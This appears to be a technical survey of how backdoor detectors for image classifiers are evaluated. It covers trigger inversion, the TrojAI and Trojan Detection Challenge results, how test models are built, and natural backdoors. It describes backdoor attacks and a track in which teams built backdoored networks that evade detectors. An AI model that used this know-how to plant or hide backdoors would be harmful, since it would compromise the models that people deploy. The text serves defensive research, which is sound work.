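Neural Cleanse repairs a backdoored model by retraining it on correctly labelled pictures that contain the recovered trigger. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) calls this unlearning. If the detector named the wrong class, the defender trains the model to ignore the pattern recovered for that class, and the attacker's trigger may keep working.

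*GARD* (2026) isolates the effect of identifying the wrong target in an experiment on CLIP, using an attack whose target class is "banana". The experiment tests InverTune, a repair method that identifies the target, recovers a trigger for it and adjusts the model. InverTune correctly identified "banana" when the attack used its original trigger. When the researchers changed the trigger's structure, it identified "screen" instead, and the attack still succeeded 72.62% of the time after the repair. They then gave InverTune the correct target and changed nothing else, and the repair reduced the attack success rate to 3.45%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 54.59% with either target. Yes/no scoring, which records only whether a backdoor was detected, would have counted the "screen" result as a success.

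Knowing the target class may matter more than recovering the exact trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that unlearning with the right class can bring the attack success rate below 30% even when the defender uses randomly generated images as triggers. This helps explain why researchers long focused more on finding the class than on reconstructing the trigger. The paper still argues for more precise reconstruction, because some newer attacks hide the trigger behind features of the source class, and an imprecise search tends to find those features instead.

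Dong and colleagues propose a filter for owners who cannot retrain the model because they only have access to it through an online service. The defender adds the recovered trigger to each incoming picture and compares the model's output before and after. An ordinary picture's output changes a lot, because the trigger pushes the picture into the target class. A picture that contains the attacker's trigger is already in the target class, so its output hardly changes, and the filter rejects it. With triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse, the filter separated the two kinds of picture with an average ROC-AUC between 0.98 and 1.00 on three datasets. The filter also depends on having the right class, because a trigger for another class would probably change the output for both kinds of picture, and the filter could not tell them apart.

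An evaluator can also measure the repair directly. In its rounds on repairing models, TrojAI used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 0.9 of the attack success rate and keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, so the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This measure doesn't require deciding which named classes count as correct, but it tests the detector and the repair method together, so either could cause a low score.

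### Partial credit for several targets

An attacker can plant several triggers with different targets in one model. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes such a model, with classes 0, 1 and 2 as targets. Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0 and 2 but not 1. Yes/no scoring counts this as a success, while class-by-class scoring gives a recall of two thirds. The paper, which proposes the attack, counts the result as a failure of the detector because the attacker can still use class 1. It also reports that the triggers recovered for the other two classes looked nothing like the planted ones.

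Each of these scores suits a different user. An owner who discards flagged models needs at most one correct target, while an owner who repairs them needs all three, because a model with one working backdoor is still dangerous. An evaluator who doesn't know what the owner will do can report two rates, one for finding at least one target and one for finding every target and nothing else.

A detector can name every target class and still miss a trigger. Guo and colleagues planted two triggers with the same target in the same model. On the first inspection, TABOR and Neural Cleanse both named the target, which would have earned them full marks under a strict class-based score, but each recovered only one of the two triggers. The researchers then removed the recovered trigger by unlearning and ran the detectors again. TABOR found the second trigger in the traffic-sign model but not in the ImageNet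 model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither.

Source classes are even harder to score because the trigger can also work on classes that the attacker did not intend as sources, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis call collateral damage. A detector that lists those classes as additional sources correctly describes the model's behavior but not the attacker's intent. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one with several intended sources, so their detector reports only the most extreme (source, target) pair.

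An evaluation can also score each class separately instead of giving each model a single verdict. In their work on two-class models and multiple attacks, Xiang and colleagues measured how well their statistic distinguished target classes from non-target classes. This gives partial credit automatically, since a detector that finds two of three targets gets two of those classes right and one wrong. But all the classes in a model come from the same training run, so ten correct classes in one model are much weaker evidence than one correct class in each of ten models.

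### Cross-entropy and the cost of confidence

All these counts depend on the cut-off at which the detector flags a model. Some measures instead use the detector's scores directly. TrojAI began with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes.

Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors often classified models correctly at a 50% threshold, but that their probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the models to which it assigns an 80% probability are backdoored. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% probability of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. The penalty rises to 6.9 at 99.9% and is infinite at 100%, although the detector classifies the model as backdoored in all three cases.

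Consider a detector that is right about 90 of 100 models and always 99.9% confident. Its cross-entropy is

(90 × 0.001 + 10 × 6.908)/100 = 0.69

A detector that answers "50%" for every model, and so tells us nothing, also scores 0.69.

The teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, replacing extreme values with more moderate ones. Suppose a detector is right about 95 of 100 models and always 99.9% confident. Its cross-entropy is 0.35. Clipping its probabilities to between 5% and 95% lowers the cross-entropy to 0.20, even though it still gets the same 95 models right. Teams spent considerable time on calibration, and TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure so that the score would reflect how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones.

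A detector's cross-entropy can vary considerably even when its ROC-AUC stays the same. One TrojAI detector, which classifies models by statistics of their weights, had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 in both a language model round and a reinforcement learning round, but its cross-entropy was 0.09 in the first and 0.23 in the second. Reese and colleagues attribute high cross-entropy like this to occasional confident mistakes. An owner with a single model to judge would want to know about those mistakes, so the switch to ROC-AUC lost useful information.

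### What ROC-AUC leaves out

To see what ROC-AUC measures, suppose the detector in the worked example gave its 20 models these anomaly scores, and flagged those with a score above 2:

- Backdoored: 5.1, 4.6, 4.0, 3.7, 3.3, 2.9, 2.6, 2.2, 1.5, 0.9
- Clean: 3.1, 2.4, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0.7

There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one. The backdoored model has the higher score in 84 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and 1 means that every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off.

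| Cut-off | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 1.45 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.85 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The ROC-AUC is 0.84 for all four rows, but an owner has to choose one row, usually without a collection of test models to guide the choice. If we add 3 to each score, the order and the ROC-AUC stay the same, but a detector with a fixed cut-off of 2 now flags every model. So even a detector with a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 could raise a false alarm on every clean model.

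ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on which target class the detector names. The detector in the example named the wrong target in two of the models it flagged, but its ROC-AUC would be the same if it had named the wrong target in all eight.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is closer to what an owner needs to know. The evaluator lowers the cut-off until the detector flags 95% of the backdoored models, then measures the share of clean models that it also flags. With ten backdoored models, the detector has to flag all ten, because nine would be only 90%. The cut-off must then be below 0.9, and the false-positive rate is 80%. This result depends entirely on the lowest-scoring backdoored model. If it had scored 1.5 instead of 0.9, the false-positive rate would have been 40%. The measure is more stable with 500 backdoored models, because the detector can miss the 25 with the lowest scores and still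 reach 95%.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest public test of detection and target naming side by side. This 2022 competition had one track for deciding whether a model was backdoored and another for naming the target.

The detection track used 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored. Teams received 1,000 networks labeled as clean or backdoored to develop or train their detectors. Another 1,000 were used for validation and the last 1,000 for the final test. The target track used 2,000 networks, with 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the test. Teams knew that all of these were backdoored. In both tracks, equal numbers of networks were trained on each of four image datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and German traffic signs. The attacks were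 all-to-one with randomly chosen targets, and the triggers were either small patches or faint patterns over the whole image.

The organisers made the backdoors hard to find. They started from clean networks and trained them further to respond to the trigger, while penalising changes that would make them look different from other clean networks. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger.

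The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) scored detection mainly by ROC-AUC, and its *Tracks* page lists the false-positive rate at 95% recall as a secondary measure. It scored the target track by accuracy, the share of networks whose target the team named correctly. Teams in that track could submit five times a day on the validation networks but only five times in total on the test networks, which limited how far they could tune their methods to the test answers.

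The organisers ran three published detectors as baselines: Neural Cleanse, ABS (which stimulates individual neurons to look for a backdoor) and MNTD (which learns from example networks). The table gives their results on the test networks, with ROC-AUC as a percentage.

| Track | Measure | MNTD | ABS | Neural Cleanse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | ROC-AUC (%) | 63.4 | 62.9 | 73.7 | 99.98 |
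| Target naming | Accuracy (%) | 28.6 | 41.6 | 55.7 | 98.6 |

Random guessing would score 50% in the detection track and about 6% in the target track, the average of one in 10, one in 10, one in 100 and one in 43. Neural Cleanse was far better than chance at naming the target, even though it was mediocre at telling backdoored networks from clean ones. This is possible because a detector can name the target just by ranking the classes within one network. Detecting the backdoor requires scores that are comparable across networks, and a clean network may happen to have one class with a very small trigger.

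The order of the detectors also changed between tracks. MNTD was slightly ahead of ABS in detection but well behind it in naming the target class. The Exness team won the detection track and came third in the target track, while the HRI team did the reverse. Exness's detection method used simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and worked well on three of the four image collections. A detector can use such statistics to flag a network as unusual without identifying the target class.

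The winning scores show that these backdoors left clear traces, although the organisers had designed them to evade existing detectors. The winning detectors may not do as well on an unfamiliar attack, because the teams had hundreds of labelled networks made the same way as the test networks, and most winners used different methods for different image collections. Neural Cleanse works without such examples, so it was at a disadvantage.

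A third track, in which teams built backdoored networks to evade detection, revealed a flaw in using ROC-AUC as a target. Teams had to minimize the highest ROC-AUC among a set of detectors, and some pushed the value for certain detectors below 50%. But a detector with a ROC-AUC of 30% is still informative, because it usually ranks clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones, and a defender who reverses its scores gets 70%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that, after they allowed for it, the winning entries still beat the baseline attacks.

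Separate tracks show which task a method is good at, but they don't give a strict detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 backdoored models and ranks the true target class first in 60 of the 100. The strict detection rate can be anywhere from 40%, if all 20 missed models are among those 60, to 60%, if none are. For the challenge, even this range can't be calculated, because the two tracks used different networks and ROC-AUC doesn't give an alarm rate. To calculate the strict rate, an evaluator has to run the same detector on the same models and record both the verdict and the named class for each one.

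## How the test models are made

To build a set of test models, an evaluator first chooses image datasets and network architectures. For each backdoored model, the evaluator samples a trigger, a target class and a poisoning rate, trains the network from fresh random weights, and checks that it classifies clean images well and that the trigger makes it predict the target class. The evaluator trains clean models the same way, but without the trigger. Choices at each step can make a detector look better or worse than it would on the models a buyer receives.

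Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI programme's test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Of these, 6,479 were image classifiers for five rounds of detection tests, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on its own computers.

### Choosing what varies

In the first round, in June 2020, the models sorted invented traffic signs into five classes. Software pasted the signs onto photographs of roads and added rain, fog, rotation and other disturbances. NIST's documentation page for the round, *image-classification-jun2020*, describes the trigger as a single-colour polygon on the sign. The test team deliberately varied the network design (three kinds), the size of the trigger (about 6% or 20% of the sign's area) and the share of pictures in the target class that contained it (about 10% or 50%). It chose the polygon's colour and number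 of sides (3 to 12) at random.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, with about 42 of the 500 backdoored training models in each. The models are spread over all the combinations so that the effect of each property can be measured separately. If all the large triggers had been in one network design, nobody could tell whether the size or the design made a backdoor easy to find. In this round, none of the three properties correlated strongly with the detectors' cross-entropy. The triggers' colours and shapes are random because a detector that learns from examples could otherwise learn to recognise one particular trigger, such as a yellow square.

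The 50% in this design is a share of the target class, whereas a poisoning rate is usually a share of all training pictures. With five equally large classes, half of one class is 10% of the whole set, so TrojAI's "50%" and another evaluation's "10%" can describe the same amount of poisoning.

Later rounds had more complicated attacks. Reese and colleagues describe models with up to four triggers, triggers that work only in one position or one colour, and colour filters that cover the whole picture. Each addition changes the population of models, so a detection rate from one round does not estimate the rate in the next.

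### Discarding the models that fail

A training run can produce an unusable model if the trigger works too rarely or the network makes too many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Models in the first TrojAI round had to classify more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes a collection of 28,235 models that the programme trained but did not release with its rounds, which is more than all the official sets contain together. Some were surplus, and others fell short on accuracy or attack success rate. For the fourth image round alone, the collection has 1,835 models, compared with 1,583 in the official sets. These counts don't separate the surplus models from the failures, so they don't give a failure rate.

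Discarding failed attacks is reasonable, since an attacker would probably also test the trigger before handing over the model, but it changes what the detection rate means. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts to plant a backdoor, and 70 of the models reach an attack success rate of 90%. The detector flags 63 of these 70 models but only 12 of the other 30. The detection rate is 90% if the evaluator discards the 30 failed attacks, and 75% if they are included. The lower figure is more relevant when an attacker would accept a trigger that works half the time, for example because they can try again after a failure.

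Discarding can also distort the mix of target classes. If a backdoor for "bird" fails more often than one for "truck", too few of the remaining models will have "bird" as the target, even though the evaluator drew the targets at random. The evaluator can restore the mix by keeping each drawn target and retraining with new seeds until the attack works, although the weak backdoors will still be missing. Readers can judge the effect of discarding only if the evaluator reports the cut-off and the number of discarded models.

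Reese and colleagues wanted all the models, including the clean ones, to be highly accurate because a detector may mistake a clean network's ordinary errors for a backdoor. They also made the models as resistant as they reasonably could to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a network with no backdoor. Both measures make it easier to attribute a detector's alarms to the planted triggers. But a buyer's clean model may be less accurate and less resistant, so the false-positive rate on such models could be higher than in the test.

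The labels "clean" and "backdoored" need checking too. Because of a software bug, six models in the first TrojAI round were labeled "poisoned" even though their training images contained no trigger. NIST lists four of them in the training set and two in the test set. If half of the 100 test models were labeled poisoned, as in the training set, a perfect detector would have classified those two as clean and received a detection rate of 48/50, or 96%. In a later round on language models, some models labeled clean contained a backdoor. Measuring the attack success rate of every model, including those labeled clean, would expose both kinds of mistake.

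### Matching the clean models

Clean and backdoored models can easily differ in more than the trigger. An evaluator might make backdoored models by training finished clean ones for another 20 passes through the data, now with triggered pictures. If the extra training makes the weights larger, a detector that only measures their size could separate the two groups perfectly. It would also flag any clean model whose owner trained it longer than usual. To prevent this, the evaluator can give the clean models 20 extra passes as well, using ordinary pictures.

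Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found direct evidence of this problem in language models. A detector with no false positives under the original training settings flagged two of six clean models in a test that included models trained at a quarter of the original learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights).

Training clean and backdoored models with identical settings doesn't guarantee that they will match in accuracy or training length. If training stops automatically once accuracy no longer improves, a network that also has to learn a trigger may train for longer than a clean one. Evaluators can check for such differences by using accuracy, or the number of passes through the training data, as a detector's score. A ROC-AUC far from 0.5 would mean that this number alone can largely distinguish backdoored models from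 clean ones. The backdoor itself may cause some of the difference, but a detector that relies on that difference will have trouble with clean models that other people trained differently.

### Fresh weights or a common parent

An evaluator can train every model from new random weights or fine-tune copies of one finished network (the parent), training each a little further. Starting from random weights takes longer but produces a more varied population because, as Reese and colleagues explain, copies of one parent stay close to it and to one another.

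Backdoors are easier to find in the weights of fine-tuned models than in those of models trained from scratch. A developer who has the parent model can subtract its weights, as Huster and colleagues do, and a backdoor accounts for a much larger part of the remainder than of the full weights. Without the parent, a backdoored model may still stand out, because clean models fine-tuned from the same parent are so similar. TrojAI therefore trained from scratch whenever it could. This was too expensive for larger networks, and TrojAI used fine-tuning in all its rounds on large language models and in some of its later tests on images.

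Whether the test models are fine-tuned or trained from scratch can also change which detector looks best. In Reese and colleagues' experience, weight-analysis detectors did better on fine-tuned models, while trigger-inversion detectors did better on models trained from scratch. A comparison on only one kind of model would therefore favour one of these approaches.

A common parent also makes the models less informative about false positives. Suppose the parent, by an accident of training, changes its answer to "bird" after an unusually small change to the picture. Most of its clean copies will probably inherit this weakness, and a detector may flag nearly all of them. With a different parent, it might flag none. An evaluator with 50 clean copies of one parent could report a false-positive rate near 100% or near zero, depending on the parent. Using several parents would reveal this variation.

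Fine-tuned models are still the right test for some threats. An attacker can download a public model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor, and upload the result under a similar name. A defender who knows which public model it came from can make the same subtraction as the evaluator. The resulting detection rate does not apply to a model from an unknown source, so evaluators should report results for the two kinds of model separately.

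### Training, test and holdout sets

Training enough models takes a lot of computing time. A simple image model for TrojAI took five to ten hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, training the 1,583 models of the fourth image round on a single A100 would have taken 11 to 22 months. In that round, the test team could choose from about 900 million combinations of properties, but a later analysis covered about 300 models.

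TrojAI split each round's models into three sets. Teams received the training set, with the correct answers, to develop and tune their detectors. NIST kept the other two sets. It used the test set for the public ranking and the holdout set to check whether teams had adapted their detectors to the test set.

| Image round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
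| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| 11 (September 2022) | 288 | 216 | 216 |

The programme reduced the number of training models to encourage detectors that need few examples. The first round had ten training models for every test model, and the round in September 2022 had 1.3. In some later rounds outside image classification, teams received one clean and one backdoored model. This is closer to the situation of a buyer, who rarely has hundreds of labelled models made in the same way as the one being inspected.

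Teams never saw the test models. Under this arrangement, called sequestered testing, they submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran these on machines without a network connection and returned the scores. If NIST had released the models, people could have examined them by hand and corrected the detectors' answers, and the results would no longer have measured an automatic method.

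Even so, the scores reveal a little about the test set, and teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 test models, each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87%. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the best test score would still tend to overestimate that version's accuracy. Its score on the holdout set would not have this bias.

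In the first round, NIST ran the holdout set only on detectors that had already passed the test with a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score for answering "50%" every time. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reports that the leading entry had a holdout cross-entropy of 0.225 (95% margin ±0.098) and a ROC-AUC of 0.971. The detector was clearly better than the pass mark, but even with 100 models in the holdout set, its cross-entropy could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.13 and 0.32.

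### Detectors that worked in one round only

Reese and colleagues later tested how well detectors carried over from one round to another. They ran each detector submitted to image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. The table summarises the cross-entropy results for the leading teams' detectors. "Weak" means that a detector carried over only a little.

| Detector's round | Team | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
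|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Weak | Poor |
| 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Weak | Weak |
| 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for several versions | Good | Poor |
| 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for some versions | Fair | Good |

Most of these detectors did well only on models from the round they were built for. The exception was Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose detectors covered more of the earlier rounds each time. None of the detectors from rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4, partly because its attacks were more complex. According to *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020), it was the first round in which models could have several triggers at once, or triggers that worked only under certain conditions. But the new attacks cannot explain why two teams' detectors failed on models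 from earlier rounds, which had simpler attacks.

Cross-entropy may exaggerate the failures, because a detector that ranks the models correctly can still score poorly if it is badly calibrated. Such a detector would need only a new threshold, whereas one that ranks the models wrongly would need a new method. ROC-AUC values for the same runs would help distinguish the two.

Reese and colleagues also compared results on the training, test and holdout sets of round 4. Detectors often did better on the training set because they had partly memorised its models. The second, third and fourth versions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers were very good on the training models and poor on the other two sets. An evaluator who looked only at the training results would have preferred one of these to the fifth version, which did worse on the training models but better on both other sets, and passed the round.

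Results on the test set were not clearly better than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had exploited their repeated submissions. This supports the rankings, although the comparison covered a few teams in one round and could have missed a small advantage. It does not show that the detectors would work on models made differently, because the test and holdout models came from the same recipe. A detector that depends on some peculiarity of that recipe will do equally well on both, and only the runs on other rounds could reveal this weakness.

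### The DFBScanner benchmark

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* tests DFBScanner, a detector that examines only the final layer's weights, on 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean models. Few evaluations of image classifiers use as many. The models cover four image datasets, 12 network designs and 20 types of trigger. Most of the images are 32 × 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the area of TrojAI's 224 × 224 images, which helps explain how a small team could train so many models.

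The main part of the benchmark has 4,320 models with all-to-one attacks. The other 804 models cover all-to-all attacks, unusual patches, backdoors added by changing single bits of a finished model, and attacks designed to evade DFBScanner. The table breaks down the main part and shows how many models the detector flagged.

| Image collection | Network designs | Attacks | Target classes | Backdoored models | Flagged (%) | Clean models | Flagged (%) |
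|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 20 | 100 | 22 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 600 | 90.2 | 126 | 7.1 |
| German traffic signs | 6 | 10 | 43 of 43 | 2,580 | 98.4 | 150 | 0.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 4 | 7 | 40 of 200 | 1,120 | 98.2 | 84 | 7.1 |
| All | | | | 4,320 | 97.2 | 382 | 4.2 |

Every class is a target in the first three collections. In TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, only every fifth class is a target.

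The paper's abstract gives a true-positive rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95%. These figures come from a sample of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, which the researchers used to compare DFBScanner with slower detectors. On all 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the true-positive rate was almost the same, but the false-positive rate was 4.19%. DFBScanner flagged 2 of the 210 clean models in the sample and 14 of the 172 outside it. If the sample was random, it would include two or fewer of the 16 flagged clean models only about once in a thousand draws. The 4.19% rate is the better estimate because it uses all the clean models.

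The overall true-positive rate also depends heavily on the German traffic sign collection, which supplies 60% of the backdoored models because it has 43 classes to use as targets. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner missed about one backdoored model in ten. It flagged all 100 backdoored models with the ResNet-18 design but only 66 of 100 with a small six-layer network.

The benchmark has thousands of models, but each of these groups of 100 has only one model for each combination of ten attacks and ten target classes. This is efficient for estimating an average over many attacks and targets. But if DFBScanner misses the ResNet model with a particular trigger and target, nobody can tell whether the combination is difficult or the seed was unlucky. Answering that would take several models per combination, trained with different seeds.

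The paper also does not specify whether a true positive requires DFBScanner to identify the correct target class. BARBIE, a competing detector, cannot identify a target class, but its 87.85% appears in the same column, so it is safest to read both figures as alarm rates.

The researchers chose DFBScanner's settings using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which were separate from the test models but made in much the same way. They fitted a threshold for each combination of network design and image collection, and did the same for several competing detectors to keep the comparison fair. When they left a random half of the attacks out of this tuning, DFBScanner's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.2% to 88.2%, so tuning it doesn't seem to require examples of every attack it will be used to detect.

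It is harder to tell whether DFBScanner needs clean models from the same recipe. In one experiment, the researchers gave it no tuning models and mixed a few backdoored models into each group of clean ones. DFBScanner looked for the models that differed most from the rest of their group. It found at least 11 of every 12 backdoored models and flagged at most one of the 126 clean CIFAR-10 models. But the clean models in each group still shared a network design and training settings, and a buyer with a single model from an unfamiliar supplier would have no such group to compare it with.

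BARBIE flagged 59% of the clean models in the smaller sample as backdoored, even after the researchers had fitted its settings to their own tuning models. They suspect that the variety among clean models trained from scratch with different seeds made its decision boundary unreliable.

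## Why clean models are flagged

A classifier that nobody has tampered with can still be vulnerable to a small pattern that makes it predict a particular class. This is often called a natural backdoor, but Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. A detector that searches for triggers can find such a pattern and flag the model.

### Patterns that nobody planted

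*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 25 × 25 pixel patch that, when placed in the top-left corner, made a clean, downloaded ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch shows something like a junco's eyes and beak. The model had presumably learned to recognise juncos by these features, and a few of them in a corner were enough to outweigh the hummingbird's features.

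Natural backdoors also arise when two classes look alike. In one clean model from TrojAI's second image round, two of the traffic signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons, found a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol and made the model classify the first sign as the second. Any accurate classifier has to change its answer when that symbol changes, so better training could not have removed this trigger. ABS and Neural Cleanse both flagged the model.

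The size of a pattern doesn't show whether anyone planted it. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector has to consider triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. With that limit, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean training models. A lower limit would have reduced the false alarms, but ABS would have missed the larger planted triggers.

Sometimes the pattern may hardly work on new pictures, whereas the junco patch worked on most hummingbirds. The search only requires the pattern to succeed on the clean pictures that the detector has, and TrojAI's fourth image round provided 2 to 5 of these, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues found that ABS had its highest false-positive rate in this round, because it is easy to find a pattern that fools a model on so few pictures.

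Neural Cleanse can find natural patterns even in a model that has a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows a CIFAR-10 example in which it recovered a pattern resembling an airplane. The model classified this pattern as "airplane", although the attacker had not planted it.

### A false alarm or a real weakness?

Liu and colleagues count flagging a model for the junco patch as a false alarm. They argue that similar classes will always have natural backdoors, that the model's creators are not to blame, and that backdoor detectors should raise as few false warnings as virus scanners do. A user can keep a model with a natural backdoor and use it carefully, but should not use one that somebody has sabotaged.

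A year later, all six of these researchers took a different view as part of a larger group. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can use either. In one ordinary ImageNet model, they found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to one class. A planted patch in another model covered 4.6% of the picture. They examined 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

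The false-positive rate depends on whether unattacked models with natural backdoors count as clean. Suppose a detector flags 20 of 100 models that nobody attacked, and the patterns it recovered work on new pictures in 15 of the 20. If every unattacked model counts as clean, the false-positive rate is 20%. Now suppose 60 of the 100 models have a natural backdoor, and the evaluator counts them as vulnerable instead. Only 40 clean models remain, of which the detector flagged 5, so the false-positive rate falls to 12.5%. But the 45 vulnerable models that the detector did not flag now count as misses.

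Under the second definition, none of the 56 models that Tao and colleagues examined would count as clean, so an evaluator could not calculate a false-positive rate. The detectors would also look much worse at finding weaknesses, since existing ones found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors.

Which definition is more useful depends on what the owner wants to know. An owner who suspects the supplier needs to know whether someone planted a trigger, while one whose system faces hostile users also needs to know about patterns that nobody planted. Planted triggers are more convenient for an attacker, who can choose an easy one, such as a Post-it note, and knows it in advance. To exploit a natural backdoor, an attacker needs access to the model (or a good copy), and has to search for a pattern and then reproduce whatever the search finds.

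Natural backdoors also seem harder to repair than injected ones. Liu and colleagues applied unlearning to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, the trigger size rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The experiment was small, but its results fit the explanation that natural triggers consist of features the model needs.

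TrojAI and the other evaluations described so far use the first definition, so a clean model with a natural backdoor counts as a false positive if the detector flags it. An evaluator can still test each recovered pattern on new pictures and report how many false positives involve a pattern that works.

### Clean models that fooled most teams

To look for natural backdoors, Reese and colleagues first selected the clean models that at least half of the teams had flagged. They used each team's best detector in a round and counted a model as flagged if its score was above 0.5. The table shows the results for the test models in the image-classification rounds.

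| Image round | Clean models | Misjudged by at least half of the teams | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 144 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | 144 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 108 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the clean training models in round 2 had natural backdoors, but they count models in which a trigger search finds something. The table's 3% for that round is for the best detectors that the teams could build after studying about a thousand labelled examples. Those detectors evidently learned not to flag models for many of the natural patterns.

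Several teams may have misjudged some of the same models by coincidence. Suppose four teams each flag 10% of clean models, and their errors are independent. At least two of the four would misjudge about 5% of the clean models, or seven or eight out of 144, which is close to the counts for rounds 3 and 4. With eight such teams, we would expect at least four to misjudge the same model in fewer than one case out of 144. The counts alone therefore don't show that the misjudged models have anything in common.

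The researchers used a permutation test to look for properties that the misjudged models had in common, such as network design, number of classes and training settings. For each property, the test compares the six misjudged models in round 4 with 10,000 randomly chosen groups of six, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If five of the six misjudged models had the strongest setting of some property, and only two in a random group did, the gap would be 5/6 − 2/6 = 0.5. The test averages these gaps over the random groups, then calculates the same average for each random group. A property counts as significant if the misjudged models' average is larger than the averages of more than 95% of the random groups.

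In round 4, the only property that passed was the strength of adversarial training. Adversarial training uses pictures altered to fool the network, and its strength is the largest alteration allowed. The misjudged models tended to have the strongest setting. The same link appeared in round 5, where the models classified the sentiment of texts. Image rounds 2 and 11 had too few misjudged models to test.

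This result is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, TrojAI introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. They also found that ABS had a lower false-positive rate in round 3 than in round 2, though the rate was still high. Adversarial training may reduce natural triggers overall but still make some clean models harder to classify. The link could also be a coincidence, since the researchers tested many properties and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck.

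Reese and colleagues are cautious about this trend. It did not appear in every round, and many clean models with strong adversarial training were judged correctly. They say further work would be needed to establish a cause, or even to show that the misjudged models contain natural vulnerabilities.

### Searching clean models for patches

They then searched the round 11 models directly for such vulnerabilities. For each model, they optimised patches to make it misclassify traffic signs in a consistent way. The patches came in three sizes and were either on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, like the planted polygons. The researchers made five attempts per model for each kind of patch, each with a randomly chosen source class.

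Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models, partly because a big enough patch in effect becomes the main sign in the picture. With small patches on the sign, some backdoored models had much higher attack success rates than any clean model. Among the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models, 73% of those whose source class had a planted trigger produced the same target class as that trigger, so the search had essentially rediscovered the backdoor. Once the researchers excluded patches that had the same source and target classes as a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. No remaining small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time.

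The content of the patch also mattered. Plain black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs were all less effective than optimised patches of the same size, so covering the sign does not fully explain the model's response.

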